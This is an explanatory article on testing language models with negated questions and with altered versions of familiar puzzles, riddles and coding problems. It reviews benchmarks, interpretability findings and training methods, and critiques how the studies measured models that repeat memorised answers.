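A model that names Madrid as the capital of Spain has the information needed to answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", since any other city is correct. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues published a benchmark of 105,048 such questions, and the models they tested often repeated the answer to the original question, such as "Madrid".

The questions come from six existing test sets. PopQA and RippleEdits cover facts, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning about invented worlds, and GQA and PTR cover images. The program described earlier added the four forms of negation, and an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, filtered the results.

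Judging from the counts, this filter rejected about 57% of the "never" questions for changing more than they should, compared with 3.5% of the others. "Never" also brings in a question about time, so the high rejection rate comes from a fault in the questions and doesn't show that models handle the word badly.

Each model answered the original and negated questions separately. If its original answer was right, GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether its answer to the negated question was different and, if so, whether it was still the kind of thing the question asked for, such as a city.

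| Model | Original answer right | Answer changed | Changed answer in right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |

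OLMo and Llama can't process images, so their averages cover only the four text sets. On those four, GPT-5.6 Luna changed 42.4% of its answers, a slightly smaller share than the much smaller OLMo. OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger models than the two in the table, and these figures may not hold for them.

The six open models repeated their original answer to the negated question more often when they had been more confident in it. Models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions regardless of the subject. A model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will tend to answer "Paris" for France too. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and test set, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their most common answer to negated questions. A tester should count how often each answer appears, because a model that answers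 "Paris" to every negated question will look sensitive to negation in a test set with few questions about France.

### Would people answer as intended?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question. Someone who heard it outside a test might assume the "not" was a slip and answer "Madrid". A model that answers "Madrid" may likewise have noticed the "not" and taken it for a mistake. The filter could not catch this problem because its instructions were to judge grammar and ignore naturalness.

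Yoon and colleagues have no human baseline because they did not have people answer the questions. Three of them judged whether the questions in a sample were valid and graded one model's answers.

The closest human figures come from *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022), in which three 13-year-olds answered 50 original and 50 negated items from each of three tasks. Averaged over both kinds of item, the best method for improving the models of the time scored 31.3 points below the children. But the negated prompts used wording such as "Generate the incorrect answer to the following question", which is clearly deliberate. The result therefore shows that children can follow an explicit request for a wrong answer, but not how people respond to an unexpected "not".

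A tester could separate the two explanations by adding the prompt "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain." If a model answers that correctly but still answers "Madrid" to the original wording, the strange wording probably caused the error. Yoon and colleagues built an instruction-based version of their questions, labelled "incorrect option", but left it out of the final benchmark.

The benchmark also lacks neutral edits, such as "What is by all accounts the capital of Spain?" to match "What is by no means the capital of Spain?" Without such a control, some changed answers could be ordinary instability. Others could be changes from one right answer to another, since a person may have two occupations. Yoon and colleagues report excluding questions with several right answers only for PhantomWiki. Both problems would make the models look better at negation than they are.

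### What the annotators' disagreement does to the figures

The three researchers checked 240 questions, and their kappa was 0.440, which is usually considered moderate. It was not higher partly because of the kappa paradox, in which kappa can be low despite high agreement when most ratings fall in one category. Here, all three researchers gave a pass in 90% of the judgements. They were unanimous for 77% of questions on whether the negation kept the rest of the meaning intact.

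On that criterion, the filter and the majority of researchers both passed 185 questions and disagreed about 37. Even if the filter had wrongly accepted all 37, only 37 of 222 accepted questions, or 17%, would be faulty. If GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer on every faulty question, its rate of change on the valid ones would be 48.0/0.83, or about 58%, and it would still have repeated its answer on 42% of them. Bad questions could therefore account for some of the failures, but probably not most. This rough calculation assumes that the researchers' judgements were correct, though they knew what the questions were for.

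The grading is more reliable, with a kappa of 0.88 among the researchers and 0.92 between their majority and the LLM judge. That check used answers from Gemma 3 12B, so GPT-5.6 Luna may have graded its own answers differently. The category scores are less certain, because only 39 answers in the sample reached that stage and the judge disagreed with the researchers on six.

### Negation in more natural sentences

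People use negated statements such as "He should not rob the store" in ordinary speech. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models to agree or disagree with statements like this about 14 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has the chance to rob a store. A model that agrees he should rob it ought to disagree with the statement that he should not.

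| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% |

If the models treated the statements as exact opposites, each row would add up to 100%. The small models agreed with both statements about equally often, as if "not" were absent. The commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came much closer on average but still failed badly in some cases. In the robbery case, the US models disagreed with "should" 60% of the time and with "should not" 98%.

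Disagreeing with both the "should" and "should not" wordings can be consistent if an act is allowed but not required. Human coders found only one such judgement in 198 responses. They also found that the answer format had caused many of the apparent failures. Elkins and Chun had counted "disagree" with "should not" as support for the action. Of the 102 responses counted as support under any wording, 39 did not support the action, and in 25 of those the model's reasoning opposed it. The coders judged that about 34% of responses supported the action with "should" and 26% with "should not", a gap of only 8 points.

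Disagreeing with a negative statement is a kind of double negative, and the models had to choose an answer before giving their reasons. A suite can avoid the double negative by putting the negation in the text and asking a positive question about the text, as in the example about injury reports.

Reasoning before answering seems to help. Across four wordings, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 varied 57% less than the ordinary version. But two of the wordings changed more than the negation, so the improvement may not all come from better handling of "not".

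### What happens inside the model

Yoon and colleagues also traced how a negation changes the answer, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. A language model processes text in layers. Within each layer, attention heads move information between words and neurons transform it. The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. Early layers carry information about "not" to the words that give the type of answer, such as "the capital of".
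2. Middle layers carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. There it shifts the model's internal state in much the same direction for every question.
3. After this shift, some attention heads draw less on "Spain", which weakens "Madrid".
4. Other heads strengthen the general category, such as names of cities.
5. Certain neurons strengthen a favourite member of that category, such as "Paris".

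None of these steps uses "Madrid" to decide what to exclude, so the model can repeat it if the suppression is too weak or if "Madrid" happens to be the most probable answer.

The researchers tested this account by changing the model's internal values while it processed a negated question. When they subtracted the common shift at one layer, Gemma gave its original answer in 41.8% of cases, up from 4.6%. Resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the ordinary question restored the original answer in 56.3% of cases. It also moved the model's preference 35% of the way back towards that answer, compared with 2% for randomly chosen parts. This is good evidence that these heads and neurons help carry out negation in Gemma. The evidence for other models is weaker. Subtracting the shift at the same-numbered layer had almost no effect in Llama, although that was not the layer where Llama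 responded most.

The explanation of the failures is less certain. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when Gemma changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when Gemma repeated its answer, which is consistent with weak suppression. But when the researchers strengthened both the suppression and the neurons' effect in failed cases, Gemma still repeated its answer 57.6% of the time. They also found no sign that the selected heads had supported the original answer more strongly in those cases, so the link between confidence and repetition remains unexplained.

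*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a rival account. It used 648 pairs of prompts, each with a positive version and a negated one such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the probabilities of two possible next words. Six open models gave the right word the higher probability for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. In 95% to 98% of pairs, though, adding the negation shifted the probabilities towards the right word. The shift was often too small to make that word the more probable one, so a tester who recorded only the final answers would miss it.

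Zhou and colleagues found that middle layers represent the negated idea, for example turning "not gas" into something close to "solid". They attribute the failures on negated prompts to attention in later layers, which favours words that commonly go with the negated word. Switching off that attention raised accuracy on these prompts by 8 to 21 points. They chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

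The two accounts are partly compatible, since both describe a correction that is too weak. They also concern different tasks. "Not gas" points to a few alternatives, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities.

### Training a model to change its answer

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called ALiT. Adding "not" to a question already changes the model's preferences among answers, and ALiT enlarges that change until the model prefers another answer by a set margin. The margin is larger when the model was more confident in its original answer.

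Suppose a model gives "Madrid" a score of 10 and "Paris" a score of 6 on the ordinary question, a gap of 4. On the negated question, the scores are 8 and 7, so the model still says "Madrid". The negation has changed the scores by −2 and +1. If β is the number by which the method multiplies these changes, the new scores are 10 − 2β and 6 + β. "Paris" has to win by the original gap of 4:

(6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4, so β = 8/3.

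The target scores are about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". The method trains the model towards these targets on negated questions and penalises any change in its answers to ordinary ones.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA and compared ALiT with three standard methods. The table's last three columns cover the other five test sets. Variety is the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

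| Training | Changed, PopQA | Changed, other sets | Right category | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Imitate sample alternatives | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Penalise the original answer | 99.9% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Prefer an alternative to the original | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The three standard methods changed at least as many answers as ALiT, but imitation taught the model to give the same few answers, and the other two often produced answers of the wrong kind. Under ALiT, average performance on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

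One reported result doesn't fit the table. When Yoon and colleagues divided the questions by whether the model had ranked the original answer highest, ALiT changed 40.2% of answers in one group and 67.1% in the other. The overall rate should lie between those two figures, but the table gives 85.0% and 96.6%. Either one set of figures is wrong or the two sets cover different questions.

All six test sets also use the same four forms of negation, so the gains may not extend to others. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023), an older template-based set, gives reason for doubt. It contains 381,300 true or false sentences generated from WordNet, a database of relations between words. Flan-T5, one of the best models tested, answered "false" to almost any sentence with a negation. It was right on 96.1% of the negated sentences built from real relations, which are mostly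 false, such as "Bills are never part of birds". It was right on only 6.2% of those with an unrelated word swapped in, which are mostly true, such as "Bills are never part of human bodies".

Training on the set raised another model, Vicuna, to 95.7% accuracy overall. But when Vicuna's training included only negations of a whole clause, such as "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers", it scored 34.6% on sentences such as "Bricks are made of clay in no context". Training on one type of relation didn't transfer reliably to the others either. These models are old, and the sentences were often unnatural. Two people confirmed about 90% of the labels in a sample of 220, but one found only 20% of the sentences plausible and the other only 46%.

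The form of a negation still matters for newer models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or as the word "not". A test of a training method should therefore include forms of negation that were not used in training.

### Edited models and "is not"

Model editing changes a small part of a trained model to replace one fact with another. For example, an edit might make a model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods by adding "not" to the prompt. The table shows how often the edited Llama 3 8B gave the new answer, with the range across methods.

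| Data set | After "is" | After "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% |
| Multi-Counterfact | 96–98% | 67–77% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% |

The Wiki-Counterfact figures don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that every method collapses on all four data sets. Wiki-Counterfact is also an exception for a second model, Qwen2.5 7B.

They also give no figures for the unedited models on the negated prompts, which makes the other three rows hard to interpret. An unedited, closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, repeated its answer on 71% of Yoon and colleagues' negated questions, so much of the failure may come from the model rather than the editing. "English" also truthfully and naturally completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", so an unedited model might produce it anyway.

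A reversed version of the test is stronger evidence against the editing methods. Liu and colleagues edited the model with "is not English" and then prompted it with "is". The model output "English" in 76% to 86% of cases on Multi-Counterfact, and 34% to 56% even on Wiki-Counterfact. The edit seems to have tied "English" to the name "Danielle Darrieux" largely regardless of the words between them. Running the same prompts before the edit would show how much of this effect the edit caused.

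## Reading results: altered versions of familiar problems

A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The boat holds the farmer and one of the three, and the farmer can't leave the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. The shortest solution takes seven crossings. If the puzzle is edited so that the boat holds the farmer and all three, one crossing is enough. A model that still answers "seven" may have ignored the edit, but it may also have recognised the famous puzzle and given its usual answer. Results from the negated questions about capitals are weak evidence for this second cause, since models repeated an answer more often when they had been confident in it.

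To tell the two causes apart, the tester makes the same edit in an unfamiliar frame, a different story with the same logic. For example, a technician has to take chemicals A, B and C upstairs in a lift. A reacts with B, and B with C, unless the technician is there to keep them apart.

| Story | Carries one at a time | Carries all three |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer and boat | 7 trips | 1 trip |
| Technician and lift | 7 trips | 1 trip |

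A model that answers 7 and 7 about the boat but 7 and 1 about the lift can use the edited words, so the familiar story probably misleads it in the boat version. If it answers 7 and 7 about both, it may be ignoring the edit, or it may have recognised the old puzzle behind the new story. A wrong answer of 7 suggests that the model recalled the known solution, while a wrong answer of 3 suggests a mistake in reasoning.

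A template suite can make the same comparison by pairing a common rule, such as "Drivers must report injuries before leaving the depot", with an invented one, such as "Drivers must stamp a blue card before leaving the depot". If sensitivity is 60% on common rules and 85% on invented ones, the model is probably relying on what the common rules usually require. Both kinds of rule need neutral edits, because the model's answers may be less stable for one kind than for the other.

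### Puzzles moved to a new setting

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all become the same colour, and the answer is no. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, the same as the number of yellow ones, so the answer is yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

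For 64 puzzles with simple answers, two language models rewrote the edited version in a new setting, and the researchers checked the results. In one puzzle, the chameleons became football fans who change teams when they meet. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the nine models tested.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
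| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. The smallest gap is only about three puzzles, but the consistent direction is good evidence that familiar wording caused some of the errors. Familiar wording doesn't explain all of them, since o1 still got 41% of the easy problems wrong in the new setting. Malek and colleagues didn't move the original puzzles to the new setting, so we can't calculate a sensitivity score for each frame from their data.

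Four people then read the models' solutions to all 97 edited puzzles. In 76 cases, GPT-4o's solution contained material from the original puzzle that did not fit the edited one. In 31 of those, the answer was wrong and the solution was nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution. For o1, the figures were 38 and 22.

### Coding problems marked with the old tests

Ismailov and Asanova looked for the same habit in code. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and edited each one up to ten times in a row. One series of edits deleted 10% of the text at a time, another changed a pivotal word, such as "max" to "min", and another replaced ordinary words with technical terms. Each problem came with either its usual function name, which often describes the task, or the neutral name "solved". Six models wrote 11,853 programs. To save money, the researchers gave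 the three reasoning models only problems with the neutral name and left out the deletion edits.

They then ran every program on the tests for the original problem:

| Edit | Passed, name shown | Passed, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Pivotal word changed | 46% | 34% |
| Technical term substituted | 56% | 46% |

Ismailov and Asanova treat a pass as a sign that the model reused the old solution. They therefore conclude that 54% of programs reacted to a changed word. But the original tests can't show whether a program does the new task. Suppose the task changes from finding the largest number in a list to finding the smallest:

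| Program | Original tests | Right for the edited task? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the largest number | Pass | No |
| Returns the smallest number | Fail | Yes |
| Crashes | Fail | No |

A program that crashes counts as having reacted to the edit. Models also failed 8% to 15% of the unedited problems, so part of the 54% is ordinary failure. Some reactions may also have been missed. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited tasks may have been compatible with the original tests, in which case a correct program would count as ignoring the edit. The 54% also covers series of up to ten changes, although the paper's summary presents it as the response to a single change.

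The effect of the function name is uncertain for a similar reason. Ismailov and Asanova argue that a descriptive name ties the model to the known solution, and that hiding it makes the model more likely to adapt. The deletions provide a rough control because they don't change which program is required. When the name was shown, programs failed 54% of the time after word changes and 15% after deletions, a gap of 39 points. When it was hidden, the rates were 66% and 35%, a gap of 31 points. Hiding the name seems to have made programs fail more often in general, with no sign that it made the model more sensitive to the changed word. The control is imperfect because heavy deletion removes information the model needs.

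Outdated tests distorted the results more in *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025). A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote 100 LeetCode problems so that each had the opposite objective, but many of the tests still checked for the original answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate fell from 95.0% to 42.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 90.0% to 15.0%. In a problem about counting passengers over 60, Claude, Gemini and a DeepSeek model correctly reversed the program and failed, while Qwen2.5-Coder solved the original problem and passed.

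Roh and colleagues describe this mismatch but still conclude that models can't invert an objective. The pass rates don't support that conclusion, because a model that followed every edit would fail most of the mismatched tests. The figures also conflict, since the analysis gives 0% to 17% for the same edit, but Gemini's figure is 42.6%. The individual programs that models wrote are better evidence. In one case, after a milder edit to a problem, Gemini reverted to the known solution even though the new instructions contradicted it.

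The remedy is to build a new answer key for the edited task. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) describes a method for altered code in which a language model replaces each expected value in the test with an instruction to print the actual value. Running the altered code then produces the new expected values, so no model has to predict them.

For an edited coding problem, the designer can write a correct program for the new task, run it to get the expected outputs, and drop any input for which the original and edited tasks have the same correct output. Each model's program then solves the edited task, the original task or neither. Only programs that solve the original task point to a memorised solution.

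### Small changes to classic puzzles

Short puzzles don't need a set of tests, but they are hard to edit without creating ambiguity. To build RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test described in *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people to collect simple problems and change a condition in each. The edited problem had to require a different approach, have only one reasonable answer and look as similar to the original as possible. Moderators checked every pair. In one of the 158 text pairs, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

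Scores fell by an average of 52 points on the edited text problems. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. On 57 pairs of questions about images, scores fell by an average of 35 points. These drops are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve.

A model might also mistake an unusual condition for a typo. To check this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and to follow their literal meaning. This raised o1's score on the edited problems to 41.0%, but scores were still 47 points lower on average than on the originals. Typo correction therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

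Another part comes from 32 edited problems that have no solution. On these, o1 scored 13.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.1%. GPT-4.5's score rose from 13.1% to 58.1% when the prompt included the literal-meaning instruction and an example of another unsolvable problem. Models seem to answer as if every question had a solution, so a tester should score unsolvable items separately.

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The leading models solved nearly all the originals. On the variants, human graders gave o3 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

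Some of the variants are still riddles. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using a bridge or getting its fur wet. The heat rules out the familiar answer, that the river is frozen. The intended answer is apparently that the dog is bald, and a model could take the word "hot" into account and still not give that answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open questions to narrow the possible answers. In the new version of this one, they asked whether a frozen river or a bald dog was more likely.

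### Whether reasoning helps

Step-by-step reasoning can help a model use the edited condition, but it can also lead the model back to the known solution. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, compared models with and without such reasoning on PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 questions based on ten puzzle ideas. One question changes the Fibonacci puzzle about a growing rabbit population so that the first pair is "permanently infertile". A reasoning model treated the pair as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth.

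| Model | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |

Jang and colleagues also tried to distinguish responses that miss a condition from those that override it. An LLM judge read the first 15 paragraphs of each response to see whether they reflected the conditions in the question. With reasoning, 96% of Qwen3-32B's responses passed this check, but only 38% of those ended with the right answer. Without reasoning, 84% passed, and 74% of those ended with the right answer. If the judge was accurate, the reasoning version's responses usually reflected the edit early on and then overrode it.

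The 80 questions come from only ten ideas, so they give about as much information as 18 independent questions if results on questions from the same idea have a correlation of 0.5.

Cutting the reasoning short is not a general solution. On 34 altered competition maths problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 29.6% to 51.5%. On the original versions, the same limit lowered it from 72.8% to 28.7%.

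Other tests from 2025 found smaller effects or the opposite result. On RoR-Bench's edited problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8% without reasoning and 25.1% with it. Ismailov and Asanova found no significant difference between reasoning and ordinary models after word changes. In *Phantom Recall*, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of one model with reasoning on and off.

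### Results from 2026

The models in those studies date from 2025 or earlier. Two tests from June 2026 used newer models on different problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the edited version, he leaves on Monday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions. In contrast, 100 people averaged 50.5% on the original riddles and 80.5% on the edited versions, so the edited versions were not harder in general.

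Fascendini and colleagues also tested directly whether models had memorised the riddles, by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the edited version. This is the clearest evidence that memorised solutions cause some of the failures.

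The phrase "How is this possible?" may also encourage a model to look for a trick, even when it understands the text. In 90.8% of the errors on edited riddles, the model gave an inventive answer where a literal one was enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this and had the smallest drop in accuracy, but every other model used inventive reasoning on more than a third of the edited riddles. The researchers report that no response used a thinking mode, so the test doesn't show whether longer reasoning would have helped.

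Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, did compare the two, using eight models on probability problems. One problem reverses the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a player picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the player should switch. Here the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that the player wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart, opens a door with a sheep behind it and reveals the ordinary one. The possible first choices are:

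- The valuable sheep: the host has to reveal the ordinary one, so this case has probability 1/3.
- The car: the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, so this case has probability 1/6.
- The ordinary sheep: the host can't reveal it, so this case has probability 0.

The chance that the player already has the valuable sheep is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, and the player should stay. Several models gave the classic answer, "switch".

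Avena and colleagues also disguised classic paradoxes without changing their structure. Most models were almost perfect on the well-known versions, but average accuracy fell by more than 20% on the disguised ones. A familiar frame can therefore raise the score on an original and lower it on an edited version, which makes the drop between them look larger. On the 20 counterintuitive problems, the average score was 59%, compared with 96% on standard textbook exercises. Reasoning generally helped on the counterintuitive problems, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best, at 84%.

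The habit therefore persisted in models from the first half of 2026, although Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided it on riddles. It also affects more practical tasks, such as medical diagnosis. In *MedEinst* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly accurate on ordinary cases but gave the familiar but wrong diagnosis in 60.9% of cases designed to mislead. *MedEinst* found no meaningful link between a model's size and its resistance to this error.

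Newer, stronger models still reproduce code from memory. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked models to build software whose original code is public, then counted how many 12-token sequences in the models' code also appeared in the original. In 30 of 186 tasks, more than half of the sequences in Claude Fable 5's code matched. Programs with high overlap did not always work. The tasks were not altered versions of the originals, so the result doesn't show whether the model would reuse the same code after a critical edit.
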